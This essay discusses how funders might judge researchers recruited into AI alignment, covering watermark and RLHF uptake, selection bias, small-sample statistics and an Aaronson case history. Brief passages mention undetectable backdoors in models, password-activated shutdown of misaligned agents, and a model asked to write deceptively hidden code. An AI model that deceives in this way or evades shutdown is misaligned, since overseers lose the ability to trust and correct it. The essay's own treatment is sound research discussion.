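A company that judged Aaronson by its own products would give him very little credit, while a philanthropist who counted uptake anywhere might give him a fair amount. Uptake could also grow for reasons unconnected with his research. The European Union's AI Act requires providers to mark AI-generated text in a form that machines can detect, and if watermarks spread because of that, the legislators will deserve much of the credit.

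### Whether uptake is a good thing

OpenAI was much more willing to use another method that came from alignment researchers, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and the first model is trained to produce answers that the second scores highly. Paul Christiano was one of the method's main developers. When OpenAI applied it to GPT-3 to make InstructGPT, raters preferred answers from a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those from the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 without this training. The comparison may exaggerate the improvement, since the training aimed to please similar raters, but the method's appeal to a company is clear.

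OpenAI used RLHF, which made its product more attractive, and shelved watermarking, which threatened to make it less attractive. Both methods worked, so the quality of the research doesn't explain the difference. A funder who counts uptake is therefore partly measuring how well a recruit's research happens to fit a company's commercial interests.

Some people see developers' uptake of alignment work as a reason for alarm. In *What just happened?*, Ngo (2026) argues that alignment researchers did a great deal to speed up AI capabilities. Ngo worked at DeepMind and then at OpenAI, and he includes himself in the criticism. Christiano and others justified RLHF as a step towards methods for supervising systems too capable for people to check directly. In Ngo's view, those methods mostly never arrived, and the work looked much like what someone trying to maximise capabilities would have done. Work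 on RLHF led to InstructGPT and then ChatGPT, which brought many billions of dollars into the field. Researchers who cared about safety also added RLHF to large language models at DeepMind and Anthropic. Ngo quotes Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, as saying that you needed RLHF "to build a real chatbot".

Christiano defended this work in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). He argued that RLHF was not very important to companies' profits, since training a model to imitate good answers works nearly as well. He thought that researchers who avoided anything useful to a company would lack the practical skill to implement better alignment methods later. He also warned that holding RLHF back would have created an overhang, a stock of easy improvements that nobody had used yet. In his view, people would have underestimated AI systems for longer, and progress would have been faster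 and more abrupt once they noticed.

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, replied that he found the essay's claim about profits very confusing. He thought RLHF was roughly the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. He guessed that ChatGPT had advanced capabilities as much as about $10 billion of extra investment would have, and that RLHF was mostly responsible. Ngo agrees with Habryka and cites the InstructGPT comparison as evidence against Christiano's view.

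Christiano's claim about profits makes it harder to count RLHF as a success. If imitation would have worked nearly as well, RLHF did little harm by speeding things up, but it also made little difference to the products. Anyone who calls RLHF the greatest case of uptake in the history of alignment has to believe that it mattered a lot, and it is hard to believe this without accepting much of what Ngo says about acceleration.

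The best reply to Ngo came from Sam Marks, who leads the Anthropic team that works on supervising very capable systems, and it accepts part of Ngo's case. In the discussion under Ngo's essay, Marks wrote that alignment progress will almost inevitably make AI more commercially valuable, because many of the most visible faults in AI products are alignment faults. He also considered the arguments about overhangs bad or half-baked in retrospect. But he thought Ngo had assumed the benefits were near zero without showing it. Marks argued that today's systems could have been far worse, for example by being useless at any task whose results are hard to check, or by not reasoning in text that people can read. Ngo answered that weighing the benefits against the costs would require judging counterfactuals that nobody can judge reliably. He says that although he isn't confident that speeding up AI was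 bad for the world, he is confident that people who tend to produce the opposite of what they intend shouldn't have great power.

The evidence that RLHF made AI products more useful, and so probably brought investment forward, seems fairly strong. Neither Ngo nor Marks has shown whether RLHF did more harm than good overall. Marks makes a point about his own kind of work that may be more useful for judging recruits. He says that companies could often give alignment work on commercial systems to researchers who aren't mainly motivated by safety. If so, the easiest uptake to get is also the most likely to have happened anyway. A recruit who persuaded a company to adopt a method it didn't want would have made more difference, even if the method were less impressive.

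Judging researchers by uptake also gives them no credit for withholding ideas. Jan Kulveit, of the Alignment of Complex Systems group in Prague, replied to Ngo that in early 2023 his group had discussed several ideas that seemed likely to make language models more capable, such as giving them space to write out their thoughts. The group decided not to publish them and worked on other things. Kulveit complained that people get roughly no credit for such restraint, and that the group had trouble raising money and keeping staff. Anyone can claim to have withheld a good idea, but a funder who rewards only uptake gives researchers an incentive to publish whatever companies will use.

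### Influence on what others work on

A recruit may change what other people do even if no product ever uses the recruit's methods. Agenda influence means that others take up a problem, research programme, institution or policy because the recruit introduced it. An evaluator can trace this influence by finding the earliest dated statement of the idea and looking for people who took it up afterwards, excluding the recruit's own students, employees and co-authors. The evaluator can then find out what those people were doing before and where they say they got the idea.

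Aaronson also proposed an off switch that an AI system could not find and disable. He based it on a 2022 result by Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues, who showed how to plant a backdoor in certain simple machine learning models. A backdoor is a secret input that makes the model do something unexpected, and this one was undetectable even to someone who could inspect the whole model. In 2025 Williams and colleagues released *Password-Activated Shutdown Protocols for Misaligned Frontier Agents*, and a reader of Aaronson's blog pointed it out to him as a paper on the same idea. His proposal came early enough to have influenced the paper, but a secret shutdown command is a natural enough idea that the group could have thought of it themselves.

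The field can also influence the recruit. Christiano asked whether, when a neural network has a certain very unlikely property, there is always a short proof that it does. Aaronson and an undergraduate, John Dunbar, have worked out for which families of random networks the question makes sense. This is useful work on someone else's agenda. Aaronson describes his group at Texas as a possible "theory consulting shop" for alignment researchers and asks them to send him problems. A funder who looked only for new agendas would undervalue such a group.

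Aaronson didn't do quite what his recruiters had in mind. The OpenAI team was most excited about interactive proofs, a branch of complexity theory about how a weak but trustworthy checker can verify the claims of a powerful but untrustworthy prover. They hoped it would show how people could get the truth out of a very capable AI system. But the theorems apply only to precise mathematical statements, and nobody knows how to turn "this AI will be nice" into one. In late 2025 he still hoped to do something exciting in this area.

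Yoshua Bengio's influence is on a different scale and in some ways harder to trace. In February 2025 he and his colleagues proposed "Scientist AI" in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. Most AI companies are building agents, which pursue goals by acting in the world, whereas a Scientist AI would only try to understand the world. One part would generate theories to explain the available data, and another would answer questions by weighing those theories, so that its answers reflected its uncertainty. The system could help human researchers or act as a guardrail, estimating how likely an agent's proposed action is to cause harm and blocking the action if the risk is too high.

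LawZero, which exists to build such a system, began with about $30 million from donors and later received a grant from the Alignment Project. Funders take the proposal seriously enough to pay for it, but their money supports Bengio's own organisation. Influence in this sense would mean that a team with no ties to him dropped plans for an agent and built something non-agentic, or that a company put his kind of guardrail into a product and credited the source.

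The idea of an AI system that answers questions but doesn't act is also much older than the proposal. People on LessWrong debated it over a decade ago under names such as "tool AI" and "oracle AI". In 2016 the essayist Gwern Branwen argued that such systems would lose out to agents, which are more useful. If he is right, Scientist AI has the same problem as the watermark, since a company that adopted it would give up something its customers want. The guardrail has better prospects because a company could add it and still sell agents. Bengio adds a more detailed design and a reputation that attracts money and staff. Without him, someone else might have written a similar paper but would probably have struggled to raise $30 million.

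The International AI Safety Report is probably Bengio's most widely seen work among governments. It came out of the 2023 AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, and the British government asked him to chair the report. The governments at the summit wanted such a report, so one would presumably exist without him. His contribution is the difference between his version and the one another eminent chair would have produced. That difference might be in who agreed to write for it, how it handled disagreements, or how many officials trusted it.

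It is also difficult to find out how the report affected what governments did. It summarises evidence and deliberately doesn't recommend policies, so there are no recommendations to look for in later laws. Some documents acknowledge it. The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities, published in 2025, says that it builds on the report, but Bengio was also an author of the Singapore document, which makes the acknowledgement weaker evidence of influence. Better evidence would be officials saying that they changed a plan after reading the report, especially if they had not already agreed with Bengio.

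### Who can tell good work from bad

The discussion so far has assumed that somebody can recognise good alignment work. Eliezer Yudkowsky denied this in his 2022 essay *AGI Ruin*, the source of the objection Colbourn quoted about geniuses from fields with quick feedback. Yudkowsky adds that by choosing such fields, they showed that they didn't go where the need was greatest. He argues that even if funders paid these researchers $5 million each, the researchers probably wouldn't know where the real difficulties lie and couldn't tell good work from bad. In his view, the funders couldn't tell either unless he checked everything himself, and he says he doesn't have the stamina.

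He concedes that very talented people have a better chance than a random person, especially if they are young, interested and have done the reading. He would have somewhat more hope for a credible promise to pay anyone who does good work a large sum afterwards. This would avoid having to predict who will succeed, but someone would still have to decide which work deserved the money.

If Yudkowsky is right, nearly every measure in this section and the last is worthless for judging success, because the researchers who cite alignment work and the companies that adopt it can't tell good work from bad. But his argument also leaves funders with only his judgement, or that of a few people he trusts, and no independent way to check whether it is good.

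Aaronson distrusts that arrangement. In his lecture he said that any science needs either experiments or a rigorous mathematical theory to make progress. He thought a field with neither risks "cult-like dynamics", in which its leaders decide which problems are important. In a 2023 interview with Filan, the host of AXRP, he explained that data and theory each give researchers an external check on whether they are wrong. In his view, alignment had neither until models like GPT-3 made experiments possible.

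The disagreement is partly about whether today's systems can teach us much about the dangerous ones. Aaronson told Filan that if AI went suddenly from harmless models to systems that secretly plot against us, he would tend to agree with Yudkowsky that we are doomed. But he expects the ability to deceive to grow gradually. He gave the example of a GPT model that was asked to write a sorting program that secretly treated the number five differently from other numbers. The code contained a condition called "not five", which made the trick obvious. If deception does develop gradually, researchers can test their methods on models that deceive badly before they face models that deceive well, and outsiders can see which methods work. Otherwise, a method could pass every test and then fail on the first dangerous system.

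Aaronson has since become less comfortable with experiments alone. In his late-2025 talk, he said that progress in alignment had been almost entirely empirical, and described the fear that its methods would stop working against a superintelligence. He would like theory to address this, but he admitted that after a few years he had only a collection of examples of what theorists can contribute, and no systematic answer. A funder applying Aaronson's own standard could call his watermark a success, since it has both a theorem and a prototype, and still doubt that he had achieved what he came to alignment to do.

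Evaluators can agree unexpectedly about a piece of work. According to a commenter on Ngo's essay, Yudkowsky was happy with a follow-up to the original RLHF paper, in which OpenAI researchers trained models to write summaries. He liked it because the researchers had realised that the method breaks down when pushed too hard, and had then measured when this happens. This was exactly the kind of research Ngo was criticising, and Ngo said that the news should noticeably change his own view. The work also produced a measurement, which is what Aaronson asks for.

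In the same discussion, Marks and Ngo disagreed about which research is good. Ngo thinks agent foundations is going very well, and that a field can take decades to recognise a breakthrough. Marks thinks Ngo overrates his own ability to spot progress by argument alone, and that practical applications are a good test of which insights are real. If a funder asked them both to assess a mathematician who had spent three years on agent foundations without producing anything usable, one might say that he was among the most important people in the field and the other that he had nothing to show for his time.

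The table applies several of these standards to the two methods.

| Standard | Aaronson's watermark | RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Developers use it | Not OpenAI; Google uses something very similar | Yes, several large ones |
| It would not have appeared soon anyway | Doubtful for text watermarks in general, more plausible for his version | Disputed |
| Outsiders can check that it works | Yes, by proof and by experiment | Yes, by experiment |
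| It did not speed up capabilities | Yes | Probably not |
| It helps with superintelligent AI | Not much directly | Disputed |

A funder who cares only about the first row would rather have recruited the people behind RLHF, while one who gives most weight to the fourth would prefer Aaronson. Aaronson's colleagues in alignment sometimes raise the concern in the last row with him, saying they want to stop a superintelligence from wiping out humanity and are less concerned about term papers. He replies that the watermark raises the deeper question of whether anyone can mark an AI system so that its outputs are always recognisable.

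A funder who chooses the standard after seeing the results can make almost any recruit look like a success or a failure. For a similar problem, Ngo proposes that people say publicly which beliefs their decisions depend on, and admit it when those beliefs turn out to be wrong. Aaronson came close to doing this when he set out his three conditions in 2022. By those conditions, the watermark addressed a real worry and gave theory a useful role, and OpenAI could have deployed it but chose not to.

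## What a list of successful recruits can show

A funder who decides in advance what counts as success still has to explain her results. Say she has recruited 40 senior researchers. Half of them worked closely with a mentor already in the field, and the other half only received money. Eight of the mentored recruits went on to do good alignment work, compared with three of the others. She can't yet conclude from this that mentors more than double a recruit's chance of success.

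### What a gap between two groups contains

D is 1 for a recruit who had a mentor and 0 for one who didn't. Y is the recruit's result, 1 for success and 0 for failure. Each person again has two possible results, but here Y(1) is the result with a mentor and Y(0) the result without one. E stands for an average and the vertical bar means "among", so E(Y | D=1) is the success rate among mentored recruits.

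The funder observes the gap E(Y | D=1) − E(Y | D=0). The mentored recruits' results are their Y(1)s and the other recruits' results are their Y(0)s, so this gap equals E(Y(1) | D=1) − E(Y(0) | D=0). Now take E(Y(0) | D=1), the success rate that the mentored recruits would have had without their mentors. Subtracting it and adding it back changes nothing, but it splits the gap into two parts:

E(Y | D=1) − E(Y | D=0) = E(Y(1) − Y(0) | D=1) + {E(Y(0) | D=1) − E(Y(0) | D=0)}

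The first part is the effect of mentoring on the people who had it. The second part, in curly brackets, is selection bias, the gap that would have existed between the two groups if nobody had had a mentor. The funder knows only the total, so her results are compatible with any effect of mentoring if the selection bias makes up the difference.

The lecture slides *Potential Outcomes and Causal Inference* illustrate this with four imaginary workers. Anna and Bob take a training course and earn $45,000 on average, while Carlos and Diana don't take it and average $15,000. The course would raise anyone's pay by $10,000. The other $20,000 of the gap is selection bias, because Anna and Bob would have earned that much more than Carlos and Diana even without the course.

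In alignment, the gap in success rates between mentored and unmentored people could be large even if mentoring had no effect. In an invented example, predisposed people succeed 50 percent of the time and others 5 percent, with or without a mentor. But predisposed people are more likely to know someone they could work with, so most of them end up in the mentored group.

| | Mentored group | Paid group |
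|---|---|---|
| Predisposed members | 16 | 4 |
| Other members | 4 | 16 |
| Expected successes, predisposed | 8 | 2 |
| Expected successes, others | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Expected success rate | 41% | 14% |

These are almost exactly the results the funder got, and mentoring contributed nothing to them. The whole gap of 27 points is selection bias.

If she had recorded who was predisposed before she recruited them, she could have compared people with and without a mentor within each category. In both groups, half of the predisposed people succeed and 5 percent of the others do, so the gap would disappear. But this only works if her records are accurate. Suppose she puts one person in five in the wrong category. Then, among the people she recorded as predisposed, the expected success rates are about 47 percent with a mentor and 28 percent without. Among those she recorded as not predisposed, they are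 about 28 and 8 percent. After adjusting for predisposition, she still finds a gap of about 20 points, which she could easily mistake for the effect of mentoring. Even getting four people in five right may be optimistic, given that Bengio's own interview with Fortune left out the preprint he had read in 2019.

Selection bias can also hide a real benefit. In *Potential Outcomes and Randomization*, a chapter of his textbook on causal inference, Cunningham imagines ten COVID patients and a perfect doctor who knows how long each would live with and without a ventilator. She puts five on ventilators, which extend their lives by 4.4 years on average. But without ventilators, those five would have lived an average of 4.8 years less than the other five, so they still die 0.4 years earlier on average. Similarly, an organisation might assign its best mentors to struggling recruits, and mentoring would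 then look useless or harmful.

So the better recruiters are at their jobs, the harder it is to learn from their results. A recruiter who gives each person exactly the support that suits them is like Cunningham's perfect doctor, who gives each patient the treatment that suits them. He contrasts her with a bad doctor who puts the first half of his patients on ventilators without examining them. In a simulation of 100,000 patients, the gap between the bad doctor's two groups is 0.56 years, close to the true average effect of 0.59.

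A funder could copy the bad doctor by assigning mentors with a coin toss. Random assignment removes selection bias on average, but in a small programme the groups can still differ by chance. With only 40 recruits, one group might well get 12 predisposed people and the other 8, which alone would give a gap of 9 points in the invented example.

### The recruits who succeed and the recruits who gain

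The same equation applies to recruitment if D = 1 means that the funder recruited someone. As with the scientists who had or hadn't read about alignment, the people who gain most from being recruited need not be the ones who succeed most often. Among Cunningham's patients, patient 10 lives longer on a ventilator than patient 1 (nine years rather than seven) but gains less from it, because patient 10 would have lived eight years without it and patient 1 only one.

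The next table, again with invented numbers, adds the cost of each success if the funder pays $5 million for each recruit, as Colbourn proposed.

| | Predisposed people | Other people |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate if recruited | 50% | 10% |
| Success rate if not recruited | 45% | 1% |
| Gain from recruitment | 5 points | 9 points |
| Cost per success | $10 million | $50 million |
| Cost per additional success | $100 million | about $56 million |

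If the funder recruits 100 people of each kind, about 60 will succeed, 50 of them predisposed. Of those 60, 46 would have succeeded without her, and nine of the 14 successes she added came from people who weren't predisposed. But if she judges by the 60 successes in her annual report, she will probably decide to recruit only predisposed people in future, because they seem to cost a fifth as much per success.

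She could make an even worse mistake by comparing the predisposed people she recruited with people who were neither predisposed nor recruited. Their success rates are 50 percent and 1 percent. Recruitment adds only 5 points of that difference, but she would attribute all 49 to it. The other 44 points are the difference between the two kinds of people when nobody recruits them.

This doesn't show that real funders should avoid predisposed people. If the others succeeded 5 percent of the time when recruited, instead of 10 percent, they would gain only 4 points, and predisposed people would be the better choice. Yudkowsky would presumably expect a figure even lower than 5 percent. The ranking also depends on the 45 percent figure, which nobody can observe. If it were 40 percent, recruitment would add 10 points for predisposed people, again making them the better choice. The funder's list of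 successes would be the same whether the figure was 45 or 40 percent.

### Lists with no failures on them

So far the funder has known how all her recruits turned out, but most people who draw lessons from past recruits start with a list of the successful ones. Geddes (1990), in *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*, uses examples from political science to explain what is wrong with this. Someone who studies only two fast-growing countries can find out what they have in common. To know whether the common feature matters, she also has to check that slow-growing countries lack it. Geddes says that someone who studies only the two successes has collected half of the information she needs.

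Geddes's main example is the claim that controlling workers helps poor countries to grow. Scholars had often studied Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico, which all grew fast while their governments kept tight control of labour, and several concluded that this control had helped them grow. Geddes scored developing countries from 1 to 4 on how much they repressed labour, and compared the scores with their growth from 1960 to 1982. Differences in repression accounted for only 7 percent of the variation in growth, and the countries that repressed labour more grew slightly more slowly. She points out that a simple comparison can't prove that repression has no effect, since other factors might be hiding one.

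A funder can make this mistake without meaning to study successes. When Geddes looked only at East Asian countries, repression accounted for 56 percent of the variation in growth. The region's economies grew by an average of 5.2 percent a year, against 2.2 percent in Latin America and 1.0 percent in Africa. Choosing the region therefore amounted to choosing countries for their growth, though an East Asia specialist would not think of them as a sample of successes. A funder who interviews everyone on the alignment team of a leading AI company also selects for success, since the company hired those researchers because their work was going well. She may think of them as ordinary researchers in the field.

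Failures are also hard to find. Denrell (2003), in *Vicarious Learning, Under-Sampling of Failure, and the Myths of Management*, argues that managers learn from a biased sample of organisations, because the ones that did badly have closed and the business press concentrates on the ones that did well. Krakovsky (2004), in an article for Stanford's business school, reports an example Denrell uses with his students: all successful executives brush their teeth. Nobody thinks this explains their success, because everyone knows unsuccessful people brush their teeth too. We don't have the same knowledge about scientists who tried alignment and gave up, so if every successful recruit turned out to have spent the first few months reading, we wouldn't know whether those who gave up had done the same.

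Denrell told Krakovsky that he had the idea at a seminar on people who had started several companies. The speaker said that these founders were unusually persistent and could win support for projects that most people doubted. Denrell thought that someone would also need these qualities to fail spectacularly. A senior recruit who ignores early criticism and persuades six good students to join him shows the same qualities. People will admire his conviction if his idea is right, but if it's wrong, he has wasted seven people's time, including his own, and will probably never be interviewed about it.

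Denrell's paper shows that risky practices can look good among survivors even if they make no difference on average. In an invented example for alignment, 50 recruits are bold, meaning that they drop their old field and spend three years on one hard problem. Five of them each make a breakthrough worth 10 units, and the rest produce nothing. Another 50 recruits are cautious and produce 1 unit each. Each group produces 50 units in total, so boldness has no effect on the average.

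Now suppose that the recruits who produced nothing return to their old fields and everyone forgets them. That leaves five bold recruits who produced 10 units each and 50 cautious ones who produced 1 unit each, so boldness seems to make people ten times as productive. If the funder counts only breakthroughs as successes, everyone on her list will be bold. She would then advise the next group of recruits to resign their professorships, and nine in ten of them would produce nothing.

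Knowing about this bias may not be enough to avoid it. In a randomised experiment reported in *Success stories cause false beliefs about success* (Lifchits, Anderson and colleagues, 2021), people read about successful companies whose founders had either all dropped out of college or all graduated. They then bet on a new company, with an incentive to bet on what they believed. Participants acknowledged that the examples were biased, but Johnson (2022), in *Success Stories Cause False Beliefs About Success*, reports that such awareness may not stop a bias from affecting people's decisions. A funder who knows about the bias should therefore not trust herself to discount five inspiring biographies by the right amount.

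*Insights and Pitfalls*, an article on selection bias in qualitative research, argues that people who study cases should worry about this bias even if they don't want to generalise. This seems right, even for funders who only want to know why a particular recruit did well, because much of the evidence about how that recruit would have done without a mentor has to come from similar people who had none.

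If eight of the funder's 11 successful recruits had mentors, she needs to know what share of all her recruits had mentors. Mentoring and success go together if that share is half, but not if it is also eight in 11. She may not have to track down and interview every failure, because a complete list of the people she recruited, with the support each received, would be enough. The comparison would not tell her whether the mentors caused the success.

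### Recruits who became known

Comparing the recruits people have heard of with each other may not make up for the missing failures, because it can create an association that doesn't exist among recruits in general.

Imagine 100 recruits, 20 of whom were already famous. Fame makes no difference to their alignment work, so 20 percent of both the famous and the obscure recruits do excellent work. Then 4 are famous and do excellent work, 16 are only famous, 16 only do excellent work, and the other 64 are obscure and don't do excellent work. Outsiders hear only about recruits who were already famous or whose alignment work is excellent, so they know of 36 people. Of those 36, only 4 of the 20 famous recruits did excellent work, compared with all 16 of the obscure ones.

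The list of those 36 people makes fame look terrible for alignment research because it omits 64 obscure recruits who did nothing excellent but includes all the famous ones who did nothing excellent. Readers might take the pattern as confirmation of Yudkowsky's doubts about recruiting recognised geniuses, though his own argument doesn't rest on a comparison like this one.

In practice the filter is less strict, and some obscure recruits become known without doing anything excellent. The association would then be weaker but usually in the same direction. It can arise between any two features that both help someone become known. For example, if people hear about recruits who either write well or prove good theorems, the good writers among them will seem to be worse mathematicians.

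### Recruiting people at their peak

Funders tend to notice scientists who have just done something remarkable. The scientists' later work is therefore likely to be somewhat disappointing, even if moving to alignment doesn't make it worse.

In another invented example, 50 scientists each have a 30 percent chance of a breakthrough each year, and another 50 each have a 10 percent chance. This year, about 15 of the first group and 5 of the second have one, and the funder recruits these 20. She has chosen fairly well, because three-quarters of them come from the stronger group. But even if all 20 had stayed in their own fields, only about 5 would have had a breakthrough the next year (30 percent of 15, plus 10 percent of 5), so a similar drop after they move wouldn't show that anything had gone wrong.

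Statisticians call this regression to the mean. An exceptional result usually reflects both ability and luck, and only the ability carries over to the next year. A funder who didn't know this could blame the decline on the new field, the lack of a mentor, or the recruit's age. The problem would particularly affect Colbourn's proposal to approach Fields medallists, since people win that medal for their best work.

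The effect also works in the other direction. Some scientists change field because their research has stalled. In the example, about 80 scientists had no breakthrough this year, and 15 of them will have one next year if they carry on as before. If all 80 moved to alignment and did equally well there, 15 people would sincerely say that the change had revived their careers.

To allow for this, the funder could compare her recruits with scientists who had an equally good or bad year and stayed where they were. She could also look at several years before and after the move. Geddes discusses a related mistake by the economist Albert Hirschman, who argued that Chile would bring inflation under control as competing groups learned that they gained nothing from it. His data ended in 1961, after inflation had fallen from 33 percent in both 1958 and 1959 to 5 percent in 1960 and 10 percent in 1961.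 The figures up to 1972 show no sign of such learning, and Geddes attributes the two good years to the policies of one conservative president. The spring of 2024 would have been a similarly misleading time to judge Aaronson's watermark.

### How many recruits it takes

All of these problems would remain if the funder had thousands of recruits. In practice she might have ten. If four of five mentored recruits succeed and one of five without mentors does, even a difference that large could easily be luck.

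The standard check is Fisher's exact test. Five of the ten recruits succeeded, and there are 252 ways to choose five people from ten. If mentoring made no difference, each of those sets of five was equally likely to be the successful one. In 26 of them, at least four of the successes are in the mentored group, and in another 26 at least four are in the other group. So chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven 52 times in 252, or about 21 percent of the time. This is the p-value, and researchers usually want it to be below 5 percent. The funder's original result, eight successes out of 20 against three out of 20, has a p-value of about 16 percent.

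The problem gets worse if she tests several possible success factors. If she tests ten useless ones, each with a 5 percent chance of looking significant, she has about a 40 percent chance of at least one false finding (1 − 0.95^10). This assumes that the factors are independent. In practice they overlap, since people with mentors also tend to have read more and to live near other researchers. The overlap usually makes a false finding less likely, but it also makes it harder to tell which factor matters when a finding is real.

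A common correction for ten tests requires each p-value to be below 0.5 percent. With two groups of five, no result can meet that threshold. Even if all five mentored recruits succeeded and the other five all failed, the p-value would be 2 in 252, or 0.8 percent.

People who read biographies rarely run tests, but they can be misled in the same way. If half of all scientists have a trait, such as playing a musical instrument or having worked abroad, the chance that five successful recruits all have it is 1 in 32. But if a reader would have noticed any of 20 independent traits this common, there is a 47 percent chance that all five recruits share at least one. She would find this striking, and she probably wouldn't remember the other 19 traits she might have noticed.

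Suppose mentoring doubles the success rate from 20 percent to 40 percent. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting this at the usual 5 percent significance threshold, the funder would need about 160 senior recruits, 80 with mentoring and 80 without. The Alignment Project's first round made 60 awards, and not all of those went to established researchers who were new to alignment.

With 20 people in each group, she would probably miss the effect. If she did find it, she would overestimate it, because the true gap is 20 points and, with groups of that size, a gap must be at least 25 points to pass Fisher's test at the 5 percent level. So when a small programme reports a statistically significant success factor, the real effect is probably smaller than reported, even if nobody has done anything wrong.

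### What a few cases can still do

A small sample can still be useful, because even one case can refute a claim about all recruits. Murfet at first thought his theory had no relevance to alignment, so if his work counts as good, he is a counterexample to the claim that only people who already believed in alignment can do good work on it. A list of successes can refute claims like this about what every success must have, but not claims that some factor always leads to success, which only a failure can refute.

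A few well-chosen cases can cast doubt on a strong claim, as Geddes shows with Theda Skocpol's theory of revolution. Skocpol studied the French, Russian and Chinese revolutions and claimed that foreign military threats contribute to virtually all revolutionary crises. She argued that a threat leads to revolution if the upper class is independent enough to resist reform and peasant villages largely govern themselves. Geddes identified nine Latin American countries that met these conditions. She found seven cases in which one of them lost a war and was invaded or lost territory, but had no revolution within 20 years. She found only one case, in Bolivia, in which a revolution did follow. Geddes doesn't claim to have disproved the theory, because she didn't choose the countries at random and defeat in war is a crude measure of threat, but the seven cases make it look doubtful.

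She also thinks studies of successes are ideal for working out in detail how something came about and for suggesting possible causes. For example, if successful recruits mention mentors, researchers might think to test whether mentors matter.

Small samples can also change how confident a reasonable person should be. Among the ten recruits, four of the five with mentors succeeded, compared with one of the five without. The funder might compare the possibility that mentored recruits succeed 70 percent of the time and others 30 percent with the possibility that everyone succeeds 50 percent of the time. Her result is about 5.3 times as likely under the first possibility. If she had given it a 20 percent chance beforehand, she should now give it about 57 percent. That is a large change from a result that is not statistically significant, and it could well justify giving recruits mentors if doing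 so is cheap.

But this calculation only makes it more likely that mentoring and success are correlated. If mentored recruits succeed more often because they were already predisposed to succeed, the funder would see the same 70 percent and 30 percent. Her ten recruits therefore give her no reason to prefer one explanation to the other. Ten thousand recruits wouldn't either, if she knew only whether each one had a mentor and whether they succeeded.

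To tell the explanations apart, the funder has to look at the recruits for whom they predict different outcomes. In the first invented example, 32 of the 40 recruits either were predisposed and had a mentor or had neither advantage. Under both explanations, the recruits with both advantages should usually do much better than those with neither. The predictions differ sharply only for the other eight, of whom four had a mentor but no predisposition and four were predisposed but received only money. If mentoring made the difference, the four with a mentor should do better, and if predisposition did, the four who were predisposed should. Eight people are too few for a statistical test to settle the question, but few enough that the funder could find out in detail what happened to each of them.

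## Case histories of individual senior recruits

Political scientists use process tracing to find the causes of a single event. The investigator lists the competing explanations, works out what evidence each should have left behind, and looks for that evidence in letters, diaries and other dated records.

Stephen Van Evera's *Guide to Methods for Students of Political Science* (1997) names several kinds of test, two of which are especially useful here. A hoop test is one that an explanation must pass to remain plausible. Suppose a funder claims that her offer brought a topologist into alignment. The offer must have reached him before he started, so if he posted an alignment paper a month before the offer, her claim is almost certainly wrong. Passing the test supports her claim only a little, because many false claims are also consistent with the dates. A smoking gun is evidence that would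 be very surprising if the explanation were false, such as an email from the topologist to his head of department, the day after the offer, saying that he'd had no thought of leaving until it came. Not finding such an email means little, since most people don't write one.

The next table illustrates these two tests with invented numbers, for someone who initially gives the funder's claim a 50% chance of being true.

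| | Hoop test: the offer came first | Smoking gun: the email exists |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of this if the claim is true | 95% | 30% |
| Chance of this if the claim is false | 60% | 2% |
| Belief in the claim if the evidence is there | 61% | 94% |
| Belief in the claim if it isn't | 11% | 42% |

Both tests need records from the time. Bengio's interview with Fortune left out the preprint he had read in 2019, which shows how unreliable a later account can be. It is therefore reasonable to trace only people who left dated records in their own words from both before and after they moved. This rules out Murfet, because the only evidence that he first saw no connection to alignment is an interview he gave after changing his mind. The cases should also include at least one person who was approached but didn't move, since otherwise they would all end the same way.

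Scott Aaronson, Boaz Barak, Stuart Russell, Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton all left enough of a record for a case history, and the mathematician Terence Tao is the best-known person who stayed where he was despite an effort to recruit him. The rule for choosing these cases doesn't depend on how good anyone's alignment work was, so it doesn't select directly for success. But it favours people who write in public or whom journalists want to interview, and we can't infer from these six cases how common any route into alignment is.

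### Scott Aaronson

Aaronson's thinking before his move is unusually well documented, because he publicly discussed what would persuade him to work on alignment. DeepMind's *Competitive programming with AlphaCode*, which first appeared on 2 February 2022, described a system that solves programming-contest problems. Aaronson called it "absolutely astounding" in *AlphaCode as a dog speaking mediocre English*. In the comments, a reader named Max Ra asked what it would take for him to explore alignment for a week, a month or a semester. Aaronson replied that he would need a technical question on which he had an unusual angle. He added that he had a terrible record of working on topics because he felt he should.

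Another reader, Matt Putz, pointed Aaronson to a prize contest run by Paul Christiano's Alignment Research Center. The deadline was 15 February, so the exchange took place in the first half of that month. Putz also asked whether any sum would persuade him to switch for a year. Aaronson replied that it wasn't about money for him, but that for his family, about $500,000 might justify a year's leave if some team had interesting problems he could contribute to. He thought the team could probably spend the money better on other people, perhaps his own students.

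OpenAI then approached Aaronson. He told Filan in 2023 that he was sceptical at first and wondered why the company wanted a quantum computing theorist when so many people knew more about AI. He accepted in spring 2022 (Aaronson, 2022) and announced the move on 17 June. He would take a year's leave to join a team that had problems for him to work on, an arrangement very close to the one he had described in February.

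The claim that OpenAI's approach to Aaronson mattered passes the obvious hoop tests. The approach came before his move, and nothing he wrote in February suggests that he was already planning one. His announcement also provides something close to a smoking gun. He wrote that he had treated his readers' question as an amusing hypothetical. When Jan Leike wrote to ask whether he was serious, he had to work out whether he was, and he needed many conversations to decide. Someone already on his way into alignment would hardly have needed to work this out. The account is his own, but he wrote it within a few months of the events, and the February comments support it.

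Other explanations account for Aaronson's move less well, at least on their own. The arguments of Eliezer Yudkowsky and his circle may have persuaded him, but he told Filan that he had been in contact with them almost from the beginning, when they were reading each other's blogs in 2006 and 2007. If the arguments had been enough, we would expect him to have moved a decade earlier. Christiano's example has the same problem, because Christiano had left quantum computing for full-time safety work years before 2022. These contacts probably still helped. Readers from that community asked the question that Leike noticed, and Christiano had made complexity theory familiar to safety researchers. When Aaronson spent a week meeting safety researchers in June 2022, he found them more enthusiastic about its relevance than he was.

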